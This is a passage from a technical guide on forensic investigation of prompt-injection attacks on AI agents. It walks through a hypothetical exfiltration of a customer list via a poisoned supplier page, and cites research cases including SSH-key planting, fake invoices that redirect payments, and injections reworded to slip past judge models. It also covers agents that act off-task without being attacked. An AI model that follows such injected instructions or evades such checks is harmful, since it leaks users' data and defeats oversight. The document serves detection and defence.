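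When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. The GitHub study used two language models as classifiers. Among the items that reached manual review, the second model labelled 1,019 as attacks, and the review confirmed 32 of those. It labelled the other 11 confirmed attacks as attempts to steer an agent's writing. A classifier is therefore useful for deciding what an analyst should read first, but too unreliable to close a case.

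### Secret markers

A secret marker, also called a canary, is a unique string that a company places in a system prompt or in data and that should not appear anywhere else. If it imitates something valuable, such as a password, it is also called a honeytoken. Finding the string elsewhere indicates a leak rather than the injection itself, so detection doesn't depend on the attacker's wording.

*ContextLeak* (2025), a paper on privacy testing, builds markers from random hexadecimal characters, rare words or false statements. A random string almost never appears by chance. If a log has $N$ positions where a string of $k$ hexadecimal characters could start, the expected number of accidental matches is $N/16^k$, or about 0.00000005 for a 16-character marker and a trillion positions. But a model may drop a meaningless string when it summarises a file. It is more likely to keep a fictional customer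 with a normal name and a random reference number.

If the company had put such a customer in R3, the retrieved-context and inference logs would contain the marker whenever an agent read the list, so a match there would be weak evidence of an attack. A match in the arguments of `call_04` would show that the agent had tried to send data from the list to collect.example.net. A marker in the system prompt would not have helped, because the attacker took only customer data.

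The search has to allow for encoding. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so the same marker can take three different forms depending on where it starts in the data. The analyst should search for all three. Compression or encryption would hide the marker completely. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which studies planted secrets for agents that hold credentials, also considers leaks that happen a little at a time, which a search for the whole marker could miss.

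A legitimate export of the customer list would also contain the marker, so the company should keep a list of approved exports. It should also keep the marker out of ordinary documentation, where it would cause false matches.

### What a detector flag asserts

`XPIADetected`, the injection flag in Microsoft 365 Copilot's records, records a classifier's result. According to Microsoft, a true value means that the classifier identified an injection from a malicious SharePoint file, which the record references. Even when the value is true, the attack may well have failed, because Copilot is supposed to ignore the instructions after detection.

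A false value is harder to interpret because it can mean that the file is clean, that the classifier missed the instruction, or that the instruction came by a route the classifier doesn't check. Microsoft's announcement of the flag for Defender, its security product, mentions only SharePoint files, so customers should ask whether the flag also covers email and web pages.

The announcement gives no detection rate either. Liu measured a rate of 69% for Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo. If an investigator checked 200 suspicious files, half of which contained an injection, a detector with that rate would miss about 31 of the injected files and correctly pass 99 of the clean ones. Almost a quarter of the files marked false would therefore contain an injection.

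Defender's ready-made alerts cover injection attempts from a risky user, network address or session. The user in an indirect attack may be an ordinary employee with no history of risk, so analysts should also search for the flag directly in the `CloudAppEvents` table. A company that runs its own detector should log the score, the threshold, the detector's version and the text it examined. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the detector found nothing in a file or never checked it.

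### Sharing text indicators between organisations

Domains are the easiest indicators to share because any company with proxy logs can search for them. Sewani's report lists ten at the end, but they don't all need the same response. One belongs to a blog with hidden instructions for AI summaries to credit the author and repeat the word "cows", so an agent's visit to it barely counts as a compromise.

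Companies that share a domain as an indicator should therefore label whether it supplied an instruction or received data. In the accounts incident, collect.example.net received data, and other companies should search for it. The supplier's domain belongs to a real business that was also a victim, and blocking it would harm that business. Some destinations are also legitimate services. The GitHub attacks used webhook.site, which has many harmless users, so the full address is a better indicator than the domain.

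A template can still match after small changes to the text that would prevent a hash from matching. A useful entry would give the normalised wording, the hiding method, the channel, and any tools, payment links or wallet addresses in the text. Nakibly and Babo have published their detection tool and all their findings, with the reason for each label. Other teams can use both to test their own searches.

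A recipient's agent may read a shared payload as an instruction, just as it might read an injection planted in a security log. Unit 42's article opens with a note telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. The note may help, but it can't guarantee that a model will comply, and a pattern search for commands addressed to an AI would flag the note itself. Recipients should store payloads where agents with tools can't retrieve them.

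Existing formats for sharing indicators suit domains better than prompts. STIX 2.1, a common standard for threat intelligence, has types for domain names, web addresses and email messages, and lets the sender set an expiry date for an indicator. It has no standard type for a prompt. Senders can share a prompt template as a text-matching rule, such as a YARA rule, or in a custom extension that the recipient's software must also support. MISP, an open-source sharing platform, lets senders mark which entries are suitable for automatic detection. A sender could therefore share the blog's domain for reference without triggering an alert at every company whose agent visits it.

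## Comparing the user's request with the agent's actions

An attacker can reword a hidden instruction until no text detector flags it, but to succeed, the attack must still make the agent do something its user did not ask for. In the accounts incident, the user asked for a summary of a supplier's open invoices, but the agent read a customer list and contacted collect.example.net. An analyst who has the request and the tool log can notice this mismatch before finding the hidden instruction.

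### What a request authorises

Users rarely list the steps a task needs. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise invoices without mentioning that it has to open files to do so. The analyst therefore has to decide what the request reasonably covers before calling an action a mismatch.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares each tool call with the user's request by action, target and constraint. It combines the user's words with a knowledge base of common operations, which supplies the supporting steps that users leave out. The result for the accounts incident might look like this.

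| Dimension | Within the request | Outside the request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Reading, looking up and summarising | Sending, changing or deleting data |
| Target | This supplier's invoices and web pages | Customer records, and hosts unconnected to the supplier |
| Constraint | Open invoices only | Paid invoices |

The analyst should judge each action separately, because a session can look fine as a whole even if one action didn't serve the user's request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user asking a cooking assistant for recipes. Searching for recipes serves the request, but looking up the user's medical records does not, even if the assistant then suggests a good dinner.

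An action can also be clumsy without being suspicious. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction and not someone else's, has no unauthorised consequences, and could plausibly help to complete the task. An inefficient or failed attempt still counts as aligned.

### Six checks and their harmless explanations

| Check | Fields it needs | Harmless explanation |
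|---|---|---|
| The agent used a tool the request did not call for | User's request, tool names | A supporting step, such as converting a currency |
| A recipient, domain or file path is absent from the user's words | All the user's messages, tool arguments | The agent looked the value up in a contact list or search result |
| The agent read private data and then contacted an outside host | Sensitivity labels, tool log, proxy log, trace identifier | The user asked for a mailing, or the agent needed a web search after reading a file |
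| The agent changed its plan just after a retrieval | Model outputs before and after, position of the retrieved text in the context | The page reported an error or contained better information |
| The final answer leaves out an action | Final model output, tool log | The step was too routine to mention |
| The volume of activity is unusual | Event counts for each user or agent, with a baseline | A heavy user, an automated job or a test |

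#### Tools

In the accounts incident, tool names alone don't show which actions the user requested. The agent used `fetch_page` for both the supplier's page and collect.example.net, and it may have opened the invoice file and the customer list with the same file reader.

The check works better when each tool has a narrow purpose. Yao and colleagues describe a user asking an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. A hidden instruction on the release page makes the agent register the attacker's SSH key, which gives the attacker access, and later clear its working memory. The tool names `git_add_ssh_key` and `clear_working_memory` alone give an analyst reason to question that session.

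#### Recipients, domains and paths

Software can search the user's messages for each value in the tool arguments. Yun and colleagues did this with exact, case-sensitive matching in their study of saved banking runs. The search requires the company to have kept the authentic request, because a document that quotes or impersonates the user can't replace it.

The accounts user did not mention collect.example.net or supplier.example.org, and probably did not mention any file paths. Searching the request for the exact domains and paths the agent used would therefore flag harmless actions along with the malicious ones. The company could check its supplier register to explain the visit to the supplier's site, but the register would not list collect.example.net.

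Exact matching also flags an email address when the user wrote only "Anna". Even when the recipient matches the user's request, an attacker may have changed the payment amount, so the analyst still has to check the request's other constraints.

#### Private reads followed by outbound requests

The agent read the customer list at 10:00:10 and contacted collect.example.net at 10:00:14. But it had also read an internal invoice at 10:00:03 and contacted the supplier's site at 10:00:06, so a rule based only on a read followed by an external connection would flag both.

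Sensitivity labels help if the company has marked the customer list as more sensitive than the invoice. The addresses help too, since the one at 10:00:14 carries encoded data. The section on matching outbound requests explains how to find which content supplied that data.

#### Changes of plan

After reading the invoice file, the accounts agent requested the supplier's page, which was a sensible next step. It requested the customer list in the next model call, which was the first with R2 in its context. If the agent had written a plan at the start, the analyst could show that the plan did not include the customer list.

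A hijacked agent may keep working on its original task. In the GitHub example, it continues the user's work between the attacker's steps, so legitimate and malicious actions alternate in the logs. An analyst who expects a single switch from legitimate to malicious actions could stop reading too early. An instruction stored in memory might not change the agent's plan until a later session.

#### Omissions from the final answer

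The accounts agent's summary might omit the customer list and collect.example.net. It might also omit the harmless visit to the supplier's page, because users want to know about invoices, not web requests. The check is more useful if it covers only actions that have lasting effects, send data out or touch sensitive records.

None of the checks on tool calls can detect an injection that affects only the answer. In Microsoft's example, a link to a news article contains a hidden instruction to write a very negative summary. The summarising tool sends no data and changes no files. An investigator would have to compare the summary with the article.

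### Activity thresholds

Microsoft's investigation playbook for Copilot treats more than 50 events per user in an hour as an outlier worth checking, according to TechInformed. Power users, automated workflows and testing can produce the same pattern. Microsoft (2026) advises investigators to judge unusual usage as part of the wider chain of activity.

Splunk's *M365 Copilot Application Usage Pattern Anomalies* uses a different limit, an average of more than 100 events a day. An employee who generates 13 events an hour over an eight-hour day would exceed Splunk's limit and stay far below Microsoft's. Splunk also flags anyone who uses Copilot from more than one city, which would include an employee on a business trip.

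A query published on KQL Search compares each user with their own history rather than applying the same limit to an auditor and a receptionist. For each user, it calculates the 95th percentile of distinct sites visited per hour over 14 days. It raises an alert if the user's count for the latest hour is more than three times that number and is at least ten. The ten-site minimum prevents an alert when someone who normally visits one site visits four. A long-running attack can become part of the user's baseline, which makes it harder to detect.

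None of these limits would catch the accounts incident, in which the agent made four tool calls in fourteen seconds. High volume is better evidence of a stolen account or an automated attempt to collect many files. When an investigator is examining a specific session, a low count doesn't rule out an attack.

### Mismatches without an attacker

Even when nobody is attacking them, agents also do things their users did not ask for. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests this with 69 families of software deployment and operations tasks based on real incidents. The researchers varied how clearly the request stated its aim and its target, but kept the environment and safe action the same. Vague requests led agents in OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex to act on the wrong target or do more than the task required. Ambiguity about the target was the main cause of wrong-target actions. Cues about how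 much damage a mistake could do had only a weak effect.

Suppose the accounts user had asked the agent to "check the Northgate account", and both a supplier and a customer had that name. The agent might read the customer's record by mistake. An analyst would see that the agent had read a private record outside the intended task, but would find no injected instruction. Asking the user what they meant could resolve this faster than further log analysis.

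Ning and colleagues collected 1,000 misaligned steps by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Of these, 562 followed malicious instructions, 210 caused harm without an attack, and 228 were irrelevant but harmless. These proportions can't be used to estimate how common attacks are, because the researchers chose successful attacks and inserted some of the other deviations themselves. Since an agent's actions can depart from the user's request without an attack, an investigator needs to search separately for an injected instruction before calling a mismatch a hijacking.

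### When the user delegates the decision

The comparison becomes much harder when a user tells an agent to do what an email says. The request then authorises actions that the user has not seen, so an action is no longer suspicious just because the user didn't mention it.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026, preprint) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. A fully specified request states the action and all its details. A param-open request states the action but leaves a detail, such as the payee, to a document. An action-open request leaves the action itself to the document. The table shows how often a fixed, handwritten injection succeeded against two models with no added defence.

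| Type of request | Example | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | Change my address to a stated address | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Param-open | Pay the bill in a named file | 63.9% | 54.6% |
| Action-open | Do every task on my online to-do list | 87.5% | 83.3% |

Filters that look for instruction-like text do not remove the difference between action-open and fully specified cases. Ma and colleagues used another language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds, based on how often earlier versions had succeeded. Against GPT-4o-mini protected by the PIGuard classifier, the rewritten injections succeeded in 54.2% of action-open cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones.

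The action-open results come from only four user tasks, combined with different attack goals to make 24 cases, so the 87.5% is 21 successes out of 24. Three of the four tasks involve the same simulated Slack workspace. A second benchmark has twelve action-open tasks. Its coding and shopping tasks show the same pattern, but its everyday-assistant tasks do not. With no defence, GPT-4o-mini followed the injection in more than 66% of those everyday-assistant cases, whatever the type of request. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent made similar tool calls for all the everyday tasks and so read similar amounts of injected text.

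The two models in the table are also old and comparatively weak. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed injection in only 0.3% of cases without a defence. The evidence supports treating delegated tasks as riskier, but it does not support applying these percentages to a current agent.

#### An invoice that names the wrong payee

In one AutoDojo case, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file. The injected text looks like an ordinary invoice, with a fee of 0.01, an account number and a notice that the payment destination has changed. It contains nothing addressed to an AI and no instruction to ignore anything. PIGuard lets the text through, and the agent sends the payment to the attacker's account and reports the bill as paid.

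This session passes most of the checks. The user asked for a payment, the agent used the payment tool, and the final answer mentions the payment. The account number does not appear in the user's request, but it would also be missing if the invoice were genuine. An investigator needs to compare the number with a source that the attacker could not edit, such as the bank details the company has on file for the supplier or its records of earlier payments to them.

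#### Finding the limits of delegated authority

A user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in one document has not authorized it to follow instructions in everything else it reads. If the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in Anna's email, the investigator should identify that email, confirm who sent it and find the version the agent read. Instructions on a page that the email links to need separate authorization, unless the email clearly asked the agent to follow them.

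Even the right document can contain text from someone else. An attacker may have added a comment to the to-do list, or an email may quote an earlier message. In one of Meta's tests, the user communicates with the agent through a messaging tool, so genuine requests arrive as tool results. The attacker adds "I want to start over" and a new task to the result of a product search, and the agent treats this as a new request from the user. An investigator can see from the tool log that the text came from the shopping tool, not the messaging tool.

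Standing rules can also help the investigator decide whether an action was authorised. If the accounts user had asked the agent to follow the instructions on the supplier's billing page, R2's hidden instruction would be in the document the user named. The company could still call the export unauthorised if its rules forbid sending customer lists to suppliers. Without such a rule, the investigator would have to ask what the user understood the page to contain.

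Some cases will remain unresolved. Yun and colleagues applied fixed authorisation rules to 694 completed banking runs and classified 23 as incidents, 394 as not incidents and 277 as unresolved. Among the 48 runs with no injected text, 21 were unresolved and one counted as an incident, so attacks do not account for all the uncertainty. A case file should allow "unresolved" as an outcome, because a forced choice would hide how weak the evidence is.

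Telling agents to ignore all instructions in retrieved content would not solve the problem. *No More, No Less* (2026) tests ten frontier agents on command-line tasks in which some retrieved text is necessary and some is an unrelated instruction. Many agents used the necessary text but also obeyed the unrelated instruction. Existing defences made agents less likely to obey it, but mostly by also suppressing information the agents needed.

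### Language models as judges

Nobody can compare every request with every action by hand, so researchers have built systems in which a language model makes the comparison.

#### Task Shield

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, describe a system that extracts instructions from every message, including the agent's plans, its tool calls and the results of tools. It stores the user's instructions as goals. A model then scores each of the other instructions from 0 to 1 against every goal, according to how much it would contribute. The system adds up the scores and treats an instruction as misaligned if the total is zero:

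$$\sum_{t \in T_u} \text{score}(e, t) = 0$$

Here $e$ is the instruction under review and $T_u$ is the set of user goals. When an instruction fails this review, the system warns the agent, reminds it of the user's goals and stops any misaligned tool call.

Task Shield can handle some delegation because it considers tool results in the context of the user's request. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list and the list includes paying an electricity bill, the payment contributes to the user's goal. But an item that an attacker added to the list might also appear to contribute.

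In the original test on AgentDojo, Task Shield reduced the success rate of a common injection against GPT-4o from 47.69% to 2.07%. The share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack rose from 50.08% to 69.79%. Each task ran only once, and the test used a fixed set of attacks.

#### AlignmentCheck

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes Meta's AlignmentCheck as experimental. AlignmentCheck gives the judge the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the latest action. The judge describes the latest action, reasons about whether it fits the goal, and returns true or false. Its instructions are to accept an action when in doubt, and to flag one only if it is clearly unrelated to the goal and has some effect.

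In one example from its instructions, the judge should flag an agent that reads a user's private notes when asked for news about renewable energy. It would probably flag the accounts agent's request for the customer list for the same reason, but a lenient judge could treat customers as related to invoices and allow the request.

With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck detected more than 83% of attacks on Meta's own benchmark and raised false alarms on 2.5% of harmless cases. On saved AgentDojo runs, which contained a single style of injection, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%.

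Smaller judge models produced more false alarms, and even a correct verdict can be based on a misreading of the agent's action. In one published example, a one-billion-parameter judge correctly flagged an agent that had switched from shopping to listing saved apartments, but its explanation described a product search. Investigators should check the judge's explanation against the tool log.

#### A later comparison

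Ning and colleagues compared Task Shield with their own judge, DeAction, on 2,264 human-labelled steps. DeAction quickly approves actions that are clearly part of the task. For the others, it checks the screen for injected instructions, works out what the action means, predicts its consequences and compares them with the request. In the table, precision is the share of flagged steps that were misaligned, and recall is the share of misaligned steps that the judge flagged. The false-alarm rates are calculated from those figures and the number of aligned steps.

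| Judge | Model behind it | Precision | Recall | False alarms on aligned steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.5% | 75.8% | About 41% |
| DeAction | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2% | 74.0% | About 8% |
| Task Shield | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 61.3% | 73.6% | About 37% |
| DeAction | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 89.9% | 76.8% | About 7% |

Task Shield does much worse here than its original results suggest, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Ning and colleagues had to adapt it to agents that work from screenshots, and they also designed the system that performed best. The test also includes mistakes not caused by an attacker, which Task Shield's developers did not set out to detect.

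DeAction's precision would be far lower in ordinary use, because 44% of the steps in the test were misaligned. False alarms also accumulate over a session. If a judge wrongly flags a share $p$ of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a false-alarm rate of 7% per step, about half of harmless ten-step sessions would have at least one false alarm. A company should therefore ask whether a vendor's false-alarm rate is per step or per session.

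### How injected text reaches the judge

A judge is a language model, so an attacker can try to mislead it with the same text that misled the agent. Task Shield reads tool results, including any injected instructions. It labels each extracted instruction with the tool that supplied it, which helps the judge recognise outside text but does not stop that text from influencing it. An attacker can also exploit the scoring rule. If R2 had included a claim that the agent must confirm the customer list before it could see current invoice totals, the judge might have given that instruction a low score above zero, which would be enough to pass.

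Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can target AlignmentCheck in this way. They withhold tool results from the judge and scan its inputs for known injection patterns. Attacker text can still reach the judge if the agent repeats it in its reasoning or copies it into a tool argument. For example, the agent might write that the supplier requires customer verification, and the judge would treat this as the agent's own explanation.

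If the user asks the agent to do what an email says, a judge that is not shown tool results cannot read the email, so it cannot tell whether the email asked for a given action. A company has to choose between a judge that can check such delegated actions and one that is less exposed to injected text.

Ma and colleagues tested their rewritten injections against DRIFT, a defence that includes a model that judges whether instructions conflict with the user's task, but not against Task Shield or AlignmentCheck. Rewriting the injections raised the attack success rate from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini-2.5-Flash. These rates remained low, but they were more than twice those measured with fixed attacks.

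An investigator reviewing saved logs has more time than a judge that must approve each action within a second or two, and can run the judge twice, once with only the request and the actions and once with the retrieved text included. If the second run approves an action that the first rejected, a person should read the text that changed the verdict, because it may contain genuine delegated instructions or an injection aimed at the judge. The case file should include the judge's model, instructions, exact inputs and full output so that another investigator can repeat the review.

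AgentTracer applies a similar comparison after an incident. An investigator gives it a suspicious tool call, and it searches back through the session for other calls that depart from the request. Yao and colleagues mixed successful attacks with 9,000 harmless tool calls, and the tool found the call that had brought in the injection in 94.17% of cases. It relies on the agent's recorded reasoning to connect the calls, so a misleading explanation from the agent could produce wrong results. It also can't be used until someone notices a suspicious action.

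### False alarms in a million sessions

Request checks are most useful when combined with the text detectors from the previous section. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are hijacked. A text detector flags 95% of hijacked sessions and 0.5% of harmless ones. A request check looks for a new destination missing from the user's request, and finds one in 80% of hijacked sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones.

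| Rule | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | 9.5 | About 5,000 | 0.19% |
| New destination | 8 | About 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Both | 7.6 | About 5 | 60% |

With the text detector alone, an analyst would read more than 500 false alerts for each real attack. Requiring both signs leaves about 13 sessions to read, but misses 2.4 of the 10 hijacked sessions on average. The company should therefore use the combination to decide which alerts to read first, and keep the others.

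On Meta's benchmark, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks with a 2.5% false alarm rate. If these rates replace the destination check's in the same calculation, the text detector and AlignmentCheck together would flag about 7.9 hijacked sessions and 125 harmless ones. Reading 133 sessions is manageable, although about 94% of the alerts would be false.

#### When the checks are not independent

Multiplying the rates assumes that the checks err independently, so that in harmless sessions a false alarm from the text detector makes a new destination no more likely. The assumption fails if one kind of work causes both. For example, when a security researcher asks an agent to investigate prompt injection, the agent will retrieve pages full of example attacks and visit many unfamiliar sites.

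Suppose such research accounts for 200 of the 1,000 harmless sessions with a new destination, and the text detector flags all 200. It also flags 0.5% of the other 800, or four more. The combined rule now produces 204 false alerts instead of 5, and only 3.6% of its alerts are correct. Giving the security team's agents a separate rule would remove most of the false alerts.

Whether the two checks err independently matters much less for hijacked sessions. If one check detects 95% of attacks and the other 80%, then 75% to 80% of attacks will be flagged by both, however their misses overlap. A greater danger is that the detection rates fall. An attacker could avoid both checks by writing the injection as ordinary invoice text and sending the data through a trusted host, as the EchoLeak researchers did.

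The ten attacks may also not be independent. If all ten sessions read the same poisoned page, the text detector may catch all of them or none, and neither result would match the average of 9.5.

The 0.1% rate for new destinations is also too low for some agents. It might suit an accounts agent that visits a short list of suppliers, but in almost every session a web research agent contacts sites that the user did not name. A company should measure the rate separately for each agent.

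The company should also measure how often the checks raise false alarms together, which takes a lot of data. If a sample of $n$ harmless sessions contains no joint false alarms, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below $3/n$. To show that the rate is below five in a million, it would need 600,000 harmless sessions with no joint false alarms. A smaller company can't establish the rate in advance, but it can record the outcome of every alert it investigates and adjust its rules when one kind of work keeps causing false alarms.

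## Matching an outbound request to retrieved content

Suppose the company's security team starts with one line in the proxy log, the request to collect.example.net at 10:00:14. To explain it, they have to find the session that sent the request, the tool call that triggered it, and the content that supplied the address and the data. Each step joins two logs on a shared value, such as an identifier, a web address or a time, and some of these matches are much stronger evidence than others.

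### Five links, strongest first

| Link | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy entry and the session share a trace identifier | This session sent the request | Which tool call and which content lay behind it |
| A tool-call argument equals the requested URL | The model asked for this request | Where the model got the address |
| The host or path occurs literally in earlier content | That content could have supplied the destination | Whether the model used it |
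| A value in the URL matches earlier content after decoding | That content held the data that left | Whether another copy of the same data was the source |
| The request and the session are close in time | The session is worth checking | Almost everything else |

The investigator can use the trace identifier and the tool-call argument to find an action, and the literal and decoded matches to find content. A content match is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues call a link a "candidate" when it rests only on a path along which content could have flowed. A candidate link indicates that a record may have contributed to an action, but it doesn't establish that the record justified or caused it.

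### From the proxy entry to one tool call

If the company labels each outbound request with its session, the team can use the label to find trace 4c1d…e9 directly. If it doesn't, but its proxy decrypts traffic and keeps query strings, the team has to use the other logs to narrow down the possible traces.

| Condition | Log | Sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| Active around 10:00:14 | Inference | 40 |
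| Made a page-fetch call within two seconds of the request | Tool | 6 |
| Made a fetch call with the full URL as its argument | Tool | 1 |

Timing alone leaves six sessions, and picking the one with the closest timestamp would be a guess. A narrower window helps less than one might expect. Five unrelated fetch calls in a four-second span is a rate of 1.25 per second. If such calls arrive at random, the chance that at least one falls within half a second of the request, before or after, is

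$$1-e^{-1.25}\approx 71\%$$

The URL is enough to establish the match because it contains customer data, so another session is unlikely to have requested the same one. A match on the address of a popular news site would be much weaker evidence. Before comparing addresses, the software should convert both to the same form. Host names are case-insensitive, port 443 can be omitted because it is the default for HTTPS, and two programs may write the same character differently, for example as a space and as `%20`. The software should also remove anything after a `#` sign, because programs don't send it to the server.

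If the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, its entry contains only `collect.example.net:443`, so the team can compare only the host. In this case, the host would still match only one session. But if two agents had read the supplier's page that morning and followed its instructions, the host would match both sessions, and the team would have to use timing to tell their requests apart.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, show why timing can't replace a recorded identifier. In their example, one agent makes five requests to a document store and Slack for the same user within a short time. The requests look like one task when grouped by time, two when grouped by tool, and five when grouped by trace identifier. The logs are consistent with all three groupings, so later analysis can't show which is right.

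The example also shows that trace identifiers are limited because one task can produce several. Mishra and Sharad simulated three kinds of workload in which 60% to 80% of events had a trace identifier. In two of them, a typical task was split into 35 and 55 unconnected pieces, and grouping by trace identifier recovered a median of only 6% and 4% of a task's events, respectively. The researchers work for Splunk, part of Cisco, and chose conditions that would strain simple methods, so these figures don't indicate what to expect from an ordinary company's logs. But any agent that hands work to other agents has this problem. The proxy entry may lead to a helper agent's trace, which contains the fetch call but not the user's request or the page with the instruction. The log therefore needs to link each helper's trace to the trace that started it.

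Mishra and Sharad recommend that a gateway between the agent and its tools assign the task identifier and tie it to an authenticated user. A hijacked agent that sets its own identifier could attach its requests to someone else's task. The gateway should also write "unknown" when it has no identifier for an event, because a blank field could mean either that the event belonged to no task or that the logging failed.

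### Separate sources for the destination and the data

The URL at 10:00:14 contains a destination and the data to send there, which came from different records. An investigator who looks for a single source of the URL can stop after finding only one of those records.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, build a defence on the same distinction. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. Blocking every email influenced by the page would prevent the task, while allowing such emails would let an injected instruction change the recipient. Their system, PACT, therefore gives each argument of a tool a role. Recipients, web addresses and file paths are targets, and summaries and message bodies are content. PACT lets outside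 text fill a content argument but not a target.

A page fetch puts both the destination and the data in a single argument, the URL, so the investigator has to separate them. The host and the fixed part of the path belong to the destination. The data is usually in the query string, but in the ShadowLeak test it was in the path, and in an attack through DNS it would be at the start of the host name.

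In the accounts incident, the request's destination came from R2, the supplier's poisoned page, and its data came from R3, the customer list. The company should warn the supplier about the page and look for other agents that read it. It can use R3 to identify whose data it lost and whom it may have to notify. A team that mistook R3 for the origin of the attack might lock down the customer list and leave the poisoned page in use.

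### Searching the earlier content

Yun and colleagues define the search precisely. For a string $s$ and an action $a$, let $E_{<a}$ be all the outside records available to the agent before that action. The search returns

$$H(s,a)=\{e\in E_{<a} : s \text{ occurs in } e\}$$

The possible sources of the destination address are all the earlier records that contain it, not just the most plausible one. The response to the outbound request is excluded. If the server at collect.example.net had returned a page containing its own name, that page would have arrived too late to have supplied the address. The user's request needs a separate search because a destination that the user typed leads to a very different conclusion.

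In the accounts incident, the last tool call was `call_04`. The analyst splits its URL and searches for each part, with these results.

| String | Part of the URL | Earlier records that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| `collect.example.net` | Host | R2 |
| `Q3VzdG9tZXI…` | Query value as sent | None |
| `Customer 20417` | Start of the query value after Base64 decoding | R3 |

So $H(\text{collect.example.net}, \texttt{call\_04})=\{R2\}$ and $H(\text{Customer 20417}, \texttt{call\_04})=\{R3\}$. An analyst who searched only for the query value as sent would find nothing and miss the link to R3.

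#### Which records to search

The search can only find matches in the set $E_{<a}$, which should cover more than web pages and files. *PACE* (2026), a paper on restricting what agents may do, lists other routes for injected text, including MCP tool descriptions, reusable skills that agents download, and poisoned memory. Text from any of these sources belongs in the set if it was in the agent's context.

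"Before" should refer to order in the context rather than order by timestamp. The logs may come from machines whose clocks differ, and an agent may fetch a page that its software never passes to the model. The bindings for R1 to R3 include each record's position in the context, and comparing those positions avoids both problems.

#### How to match

Plain substring search produces false matches on short strings. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that an investigator could adopt with little change. The exact search is case-sensitive. A number must not touch a letter, another digit or a decimal point, so 10 doesn't match 2010 or 10.5. A string of fewer than four characters must not touch a letter or a digit. If the exact search fails, the software searches again, ignoring capitals and extra spaces and converting both sides to the same date or number format.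 A value that still matches nothing gets the label "no source". For host names, the search should ignore capitals from the start.

The software should first undo URL percent-encoding (such as `%20`), then try Base64, including the variant that replaces `+` and `/` with `-` and `_`. It should keep a decoded value only if it is readable text, then repeat the process on that text in case the attacker encoded the data twice. Each extra decoding adds strings to search for and raises the chance of an accidental match, so the case file should record which decoding produced the match.

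The best strings to search for are long and rare. A customer's name could appear in both an invoice and the customer list, but a customer number probably appears only in the list. If the URL contains thirty customers, the analyst can count how many of them each record holds. A record with all thirty is a far better candidate than one with two. Similarly, the match for the destination would be stronger if R2 contained the path `/status?d=` as well as the host, since the whole template would then have come from one place.

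#### The procedure as a short program

```
trace(p):                             # p is one proxy entry
  S = sessions that share p's trace identifier
  if S is empty:
      S = sessions with a tool call whose URL equals p's URL
  if S does not hold exactly one session:
      return "unresolved", sessions active near p's time

  a = the tool call in S whose URL equals p's URL
  if no such call exists:
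      return "session found, tool call missing", S

  destination = H(host of p, a)
  for each value v in the path and query of p:
      data[v] = H(v, a)
      for each decoding d of v:
          add H(d, a) to data[v]
  return S, a, destination, data      # an empty set means "no match found"
```

The program never picks a session by time. It returns the sessions close in time to the request as leads and marks the request as unresolved. If it finds the session but no tool call, a program that the agent started may have sent the request. The next place to look is a record of operating-system events, such as the one AgentSight produces.

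Automated systems that trace values while an agent runs follow a similar order. PACT tries exact matching, then rules for common transformations, and then uses a language model for whatever remains ambiguous. When the origin is uncertain, it assigns the less trusted source. On 20 real MCP tools, it identified the origin of a value correctly 77.4% of the time, and its errors were mainly in chains that carried text from a web page into an email. At that accuracy, an automatic answer about the source needs to be checked against the record, and an investigator, who has more time than PACT, can check each match by hand.

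### A test of bindings with 64 cases

An investigator could give the logs to a language model and ask which source the agent used. Yun and colleagues tested how well this works, particularly when the logs lack bindings.

The study started with 96 saved runs from the banking part of AgentDojo. In 64 of them, the agent took an action with a suitable text argument, such as a recipient, an account number or a date. The runs came from three agent models and covered 13 tasks. Before each action, the agent had to write a short explanation and list the inputs it relied on by short names such as `in-3`.

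Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the evidence for each case. Among other things, they had to say which earlier records contained the value, and which of those records the agent had cited. The second answer is

$$J(s,a)=H(s,a)\cap\{m(b) : b\in B_a\}$$

where $B_a$ is the list of short names the agent gave for the action, and $m$ is the binding that turns each name into a record. Without $m$, a reader can see that the value is in a certain bill and that the agent cited `in-3`, but not that `in-3` is the bill.

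Each reader worked through all 64 cases twice, once without the bindings and once with them. In 28 cases, the question about citations could not be answered without the bindings, and the correct response was to say so.

| Reader | Bindings | Supported findings | Justified "cannot tell" | Unsupported source claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Withheld | 0 | 2 | 26 |
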